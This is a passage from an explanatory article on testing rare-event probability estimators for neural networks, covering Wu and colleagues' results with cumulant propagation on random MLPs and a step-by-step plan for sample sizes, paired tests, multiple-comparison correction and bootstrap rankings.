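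One way to get more models is to use untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests its estimators on multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks of fully connected layers. (The lead author is Wilson Wu; Gabriel Wu wrote the language-model study with Hilton.) Each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the network's width, and the inputs are also normally distributed. Generating a new model takes almost no compute, and the networks are a random sample from a known population.

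Cumulant propagation starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations in turn, without ever running the network on an input. In the rare-event test, the event is a value above 3 in the last hidden layer. The networks have four hidden layers and a width of 256.

Wu and colleagues used 205 random seeds for this test, divided among seven probability ranges, or about 29 per range. They compared cumulant propagation with ordinary sampling that used a similar amount of compute, enough for 5,695 samples. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It outperformed every alternative down to a probability of about 2 × 10^-8, nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

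One alternative, similar to GLD, did better than always guessing zero once events were too rare for ordinary sampling, but worse than a version that also used the third cumulant, a measure of skewness. With around 29 networks in each range, chance is unlikely to explain a large difference between methods. The error bars show variation between seeds, the level at which the observations are independent.

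The number of models a test needs depends on how large the difference between methods is compared with the variation between models. The main tests, which estimate average outputs instead of rare events, use only five seeds per configuration. An exact sign-flip test on five networks can't give a p-value below 2/32 = 0.0625, but five are plenty here because the methods differ greatly and the networks vary little. The best versions of cumulant propagation reduce the mean squared error by a factor of around 1,000 compared with sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 on networks with four. Wide random networks behave so alike that most of the error bars would be too small to see.

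Random networks also make it much easier to study the effect of size. Wu and colleagues vary the width from 4 to 256 and the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12. They get the different depths by stopping the same network after different numbers of layers, so comparisons between depths are paired. The results change with size, so testing only one size would have given a misleadingly simple answer. For example, at a width of 256 with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method does worse than sampling.

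The drawback is that the population consists of untrained networks. Training creates structure that the method's assumptions don't cover, and Wu and colleagues say the method has good guarantees only for random networks. They saw a possible sign of this when they trained a small network to imitate a random one, because training with their estimates worked slightly less well than ordinary training. Their results therefore establish a ranking for random networks with great confidence, but don't show whether it holds for trained language models.

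One compromise would be to train many very small transformers from different random starting points. A tester with six models of each of two sizes could compare the difference between sizes with the variation among models of the same size, which isn't possible with the current testbed. With eight distributions, this would take 96 reference runs, four times as many as Wu and Hilton used.

### Planning a comparison

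A tester can settle the sample sizes and the analysis before running the full test.

1. Run a pilot with all the methods on eight or more varied distributions and at least two models, and keep the loss for every target. Repeat some of the targets with new random numbers and, for QLD and GA-AMLS, newly recorded activations. For methods that Wu and Hilton have already tested, their published losses can replace part of the pilot.

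2. Estimate the variance of the paired differences between models, between distributions, between targets in a cell and between repeated runs. Do this for each pair of methods that matters, because one pair can be much more erratic than another.

3. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting instead of using the gap from the pilot. A difference of 0.3 is a little over a tenth of the constant's loss on the four-layer model. With a standard deviation of 0.78, it needs about 55 distributions for 80% power. Because a pilot with eight distributions can easily underestimate the standard deviation, a cautious tester would multiply it by about 1.35, which raises the number to around 100. If that is too expensive, the tester should say in advance what size of difference the affordable test can detect.

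4. Set the number of targets per cell from the relative costs, as above. When targets are drawn by stratum, the within-cell variance should be calculated from the same weighted averages as the final result.

5. Average each pair's differences over the models within each distribution, then run a paired test across distributions. This answers the question of which method does better on those particular models. A claim about other models of the same kind also needs enough models to be tested across them, which means at least six for an exact test at the 5% level.

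6. Name the main comparisons in advance and apply Holm's correction to them. Report any others as exploratory. The choice of loss should be fixed at the same stage, since trying several losses and reporting the best one is another form of multiple testing.

7. Report each difference with a confidence interval. For ITGIS minus MHIS on the four-layer model, the 95% interval is −0.21 to 1.10, which tells a reader much more than that MHIS came first. To show how uncertain the whole ranking is, draw a new set of distributions at random from those tested, allowing repeats, and rank the methods again. After several thousand repetitions, the share in which each method comes first, second and so on can go beside the average losses. Each draw has to take a distribution with all its targets and all its models, because drawing targets separately would make the ranking look far more certain than it is.
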